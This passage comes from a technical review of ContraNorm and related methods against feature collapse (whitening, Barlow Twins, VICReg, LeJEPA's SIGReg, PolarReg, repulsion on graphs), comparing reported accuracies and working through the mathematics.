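| 24 | 77.69% | 78.67% |

The gain grows with depth, as expected if the layer counteracts a problem of depth. But even with ContraNorm, the 24-block network is less accurate than the 16-block one, so the extra eight blocks do not improve accuracy. The training recipe also matters more than the layer. Choi and colleagues list 79.8% for the ordinary 12-block DeiT-small, which is higher than any accuracy in the table.

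It is also unclear whether reduced smoothing caused the improvement. Zhang and Papyan's Laplacian heads raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points in a different set-up, and in their trained networks the heads made tokens more alike. Since accuracy rose by about a point in both cases, despite opposite changes to token similarity, a gain of that size is weak evidence that similarity was the problem. A Transformer that subtracts only the plain average of its tokens would be a useful control, since that is most of what ContraNorm does when the scores are small.

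Choi and colleagues report a comparison with ContraNorm in Guo and colleagues' setting, but it is a weak replication. Their DeiT-small figures for ContraNorm are identical to the originals at all three depths. Their baselines for the smaller DeiT-tiny match the original ImageNet100 results, although the table is labelled as full ImageNet.

### Deep graph networks

The largest improvements came in graph convolutional networks. At 32 layers on Cora, ContraNorm raised accuracy from 19.69% to 46.39%, but this was still far below the 81.75% that a plain two-layer network reached. Pair normalisation did better than ContraNorm in some other combinations of dataset and depth.

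Guo and colleagues did not include batch normalisation in these tests. This is a serious omission, because Scholkemper and colleagues found that batch normalisation recovered nearly all the accuracy that networks lost on Cora as they got deeper.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Oversmoothing as Loss of Sign*, supply the missing comparison. The test is not fully independent, because Yifei Wang is a co-author of both papers, and the paper proposes a rival method. These are the accuracies of graph convolutional networks on Cora:

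| Normalisation | 2 layers | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 24.9% |
| Batch | 78.1% | 73.6% | 70.8% | 53.9% | 35.3% |
| Pair | 79.0% | 73.2% | 63.0% | 48.1% | 44.0% |
| ContraNorm | 81.6% | 77.7% | 63.4% | 44.6% | 39.0% |

ContraNorm was the best of the three normalisation layers in networks of up to eight layers, but batch normalisation was clearly better at 16 and 32. On Citeseer, batch normalisation also beat ContraNorm at 16 layers (50.6% against 44.8%) and at 32 (41.4% against 37.4%). ContraNorm subtracts a similarity-weighted average instead of the plain average used in pair normalisation, but the weighting did not consistently help in deep networks.

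Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler graph network that averages the features many times and then trains a single weight matrix. Extra depth adds nothing to optimise here, so any benefit of a normalisation layer has to come from better features. With two layers, ContraNorm helped on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. From 20 layers on, it was worse than no normalisation on all three. At 50 layers the accuracies were:

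| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 79.2% | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| ContraNorm | 69.7% | 52.9% | 71.4% |

This suggests that much of ContraNorm's benefit in deep graph convolutional networks comes from easier training, as Park and colleagues argue is true of batch normalisation, rather than from preserving useful directions. Wang and colleagues tried only three step sizes (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), and a smaller one might work better with 50 layers.

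A separate group, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), mapped the node features in two dimensions in *TSC* and found that ContraNorm no longer kept the classes apart at layer 32. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is weaker than the accuracies, but it agrees with them. Peng and colleagues suspect that normalisation layers of this kind scatter the nodes regardless of their class.

### Whitening and decorrelation losses

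Whitening goes all the way to the state that ContraNorm moves towards. It centres the features and multiplies them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix:

$$X_{\text{white}}=C_nX\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Afterwards every direction has a variance of 1 and no two columns are correlated, so the effective rank is at its maximum. Hua and colleagues used a layer of this kind to remove correlations between output dimensions. The simplified update in the second proposition is closely related. With $s=1/2$ it becomes $\tfrac32\sigma-\tfrac12\sigma^3$, which is one step of the Newton–Schulz iteration, a standard method for making singular values equal. Repeating it moves any singular value between 0 and $\sqrt3$ towards 1.

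Whitening needs more rows than columns, since otherwise some directions have no variance to rescale. It also amplifies noise, because it multiplies a direction with standard deviation 0.01 by 100.

Suppose two equally common classes lie at +1 and −1 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class, and 50 other directions contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Typical distances between two items are then:

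| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | 0.30 | 2.02 |
| After whitening | 10.0 | 10.2 |

After whitening, chance alone changes individual distances by about 10%, so an item's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong class almost as often as to the right one. Yet the effective rank has risen from well below its maximum to its maximum of 51. A linear classifier could still recover the class information given enough labelled examples, but with few examples it would probably fit the noise. ContraNorm's simplified update also amplifies weak directions, though more slowly. With $s=0.1$ it enlarges a very small singular value by 10% per layer, or about tenfold over 24 layers if nothing else changes it.

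Decorrelation losses pursue the same goal through the training objective. Barlow Twins, a 2021 method for self-supervised learning, standardises each feature column and computes the correlations $R_{ij}$ between column $i$ for one distorted copy of the pictures and column $j$ for the other copy. Its loss is

$$\sum_i(1-R_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}R_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum makes each feature agree across copies, and the second makes different features uncorrelated. VICReg (2022) uses separate terms for agreement, variance and covariance. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes the last two as penalties on variance collapse within a feature and on covariance between features.

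The points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) show why VICReg needs a covariance penalty as well as a variance penalty. Each column has a standard deviation of 1.29, above VICReg's usual target of 1, so the variance penalty is zero. But the second column repeats the first, so their covariance is 1.67 and the covariance penalty is positive.

ContraNorm runs on every forward pass, and its output for each token depends on the other tokens present. A loss, by contrast, changes the weights during training and adds no computation afterwards.

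ContraNorm also cannot always replace the uniformity loss. *Architecture Matters* (2023) found that ContraNorm prevented collapse in graph contrastive learning even without a term that pushes different nodes apart. But it could not replace the uniformity loss in SimCLR, an image method. One likely reason is that a loss keeps changing the weights as long as the features are crowded, whereas the layer applies a fixed rule that earlier layers can learn to counteract. Like the other normalisation layers, ContraNorm cannot separate identical items.

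### Aiming for an even Gaussian spread

Removing correlations constrains only the covariance of the features, but some newer methods try to control their entire distribution. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Balestriero and LeCun argue that features should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. They prove that this distribution minimises the prediction risk over broad families of later tasks.

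Checking a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg, checks one-dimensional projections. It draws random unit vectors $a_k$, projects every feature vector $u_i$ onto them, and penalises

$$\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\,\mathrm i t\,a_k\cdot u_i}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2dt,$$

where $w(t)$ is a weighting function. The average is the empirical characteristic function of the projections, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. If the projections onto all directions are standard Gaussian, so is the whole cloud.

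With a finite batch, this test can miss dimensional collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, restricted batches of 256 feature vectors to a subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted the vectors to minimise SIGReg. Batches confined to 48 dimensions all passed as Gaussian, with lower penalties than any of 1,000 genuine Gaussian batches. Even when batches were confined to 32 dimensions, 90% passed.

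A random direction in a high-dimensional space overlaps a little with every axis, so missing axes hardly show. If the features fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions and have the right total variance, their variance along a random direction still averages 1. Across directions it fluctuates with a variance of

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}.$$

For $d=64$ and $r=48$, the difference is 0.010. Sampling error in a batch of $n$ vectors has a variance of about $2/n$, or 0.008 for 256 vectors, which is enough to hide the difference. Using more projections does not help because neither quantity depends on the number of projections. With a batch of 1,024, the variance falls to 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the collapsed batches. Das and Chaudhari also found that, throughout training, the features of networks trained with LeJEPA used far fewer dimensions than were available.

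Comparing pairs of items is a much sharper test. In a round Gaussian cloud, the squared cosine similarity between two items averages $1/d$. In $r$ dimensions, the average over a batch cannot fall below

$$\frac{n/r-1}{n-1},$$

however the vectors are arranged. For the 48-dimensional batches this minimum is 0.0170, compared with 0.0156 for the full space. The difference looks tiny but is about 11 times the normal variation between batches.

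Das and Chaudhari use such comparisons in their regulariser, PolarReg. It matches the lengths of the feature vectors to those of vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the cosine similarities between images' features to those between evenly spread directions. Unlike a repulsion term with no limit, it stops pushing features apart once their directions are spread as evenly as random ones.

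PolarReg deliberately leaves out one property of the Gaussian, which is that length and direction are independent. Training also has to make the copies of one picture agree, and if those copies have the same length $\rho_i$, the disagreement term is proportional to

$$\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i,$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of picture $i$'s copies differ. The network can lower this sum by giving ambiguous pictures shorter vectors. Forcing length and direction to be independent works against this. On ImageNet100, a simpler version of the regulariser reached 79.98% with an independence penalty and 81.00% without it, compared with 78.92% for SIGReg. The final PolarReg reached 82.42%.

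Leaving out independence does not allow the features to collapse. Das and Chaudhari prove that if the lengths and directions each have the right distribution, every eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix without centring) is within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $d = 256$, the eigenvalues lie between 0.875 and 1.125.

On full ImageNet, a large image Transformer trained with PolarReg for 400 epochs reached 78.8% accuracy, against 77.0% with VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA. PolarReg matched VISReg's final accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. But good features evidently don't require an even spread. With a medium-sized Transformer and the same number of epochs, PolarReg reached 76.7%, below the older methods DINO (78.2%) and iBOT (79.8%). Both older methods prevent collapse with heuristics, including a slowly updated copy of the network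 that supplies training targets, and neither pushes features towards a Gaussian distribution.

The theoretical case for a Gaussian is also limited because, as Das and Chaudhari point out, it concerns the worst case over all possible later tasks. Real tasks share structure. For example, if most of them depend on the shape of an object and few on the exact shade of the background, features that give both equal capacity waste some of it on the background.

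### Repelling items that belong together

None of these methods needs labels, so they cannot take into account whether two similar items should be similar. In the example with three items, ContraNorm widened the angle between $a$ and $b$ from 16 to 28 degrees. This helps if $a$ and $b$ belong to different classes, but if they belong to the same class, it undoes some of the clustering that a classifier needs. Items of the same class are usually the most similar, so ContraNorm's subtraction tends to act most strongly within classes.

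In the extreme case of duplicates, Das and Chaudhari calculate that repeating one image in a batch of 256 raises SIGReg by 0.8% but multiplies PolarReg's penalty on directions by 6.2. They consider this sensitivity an advantage because large image collections often contain duplicates. It could equally be a drawback, because the penalty pushes apart the features of two copies of an image, which should be identical.

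Wang and colleagues analyse repulsion on graphs by writing each layer as

$$X'=(1-\alpha+\beta)X+\alpha\hat A^+X-\beta\hat A^-X.$$

The matrix $\hat A^+$ averages over the nodes that attract a given node, and $\hat A^-$ over the nodes that repel it. For fixed matrices, there is provably a critical value of $\beta$. Below it, all nodes converge to their common average, and above it, the features grow without limit from almost every starting point.

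Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, and a pattern of differences has eigenvalue 0.8 under $\hat A^+$ and 0 under $\hat A^-$. Each layer multiplies the pattern by $0.9+\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$, less than 1% of it is left after 100 layers, while with $\beta=0.15$ it grows about 130-fold. Rescaling can stop the growth, but the fastest-growing pattern still dominates, so repulsion that is too strong can replace complete collapse with dimensional collapse. ContraNorm recomputes its weights from the features at every layer, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

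The outcome is better when nodes attract others in their own class and repel only those in other classes. Wang and colleagues prove that, for two classes on a complete graph with features limited to the range from $-c$ to $c$, strong enough repulsion makes one class converge to $c$ and the other to $-c$. These features separate the classes perfectly even though they have rank one.

Their method approximates this by using the training labels to decide which nodes repel each other. At 32 layers on Cora it reached 74.5%, compared with 44.6% for ContraNorm. A version without labels reached 73.7%. It repels nodes most strongly when their initial features are least alike, which is the opposite of ContraNorm's rule. Some of the advantage over ContraNorm may come from reusing the initial features at every layer, which can help a deep graph network even without repulsion. Running the same network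 with ContraNorm's rule applied to the initial features would show how much of the advantage depends on which nodes are pushed apart.
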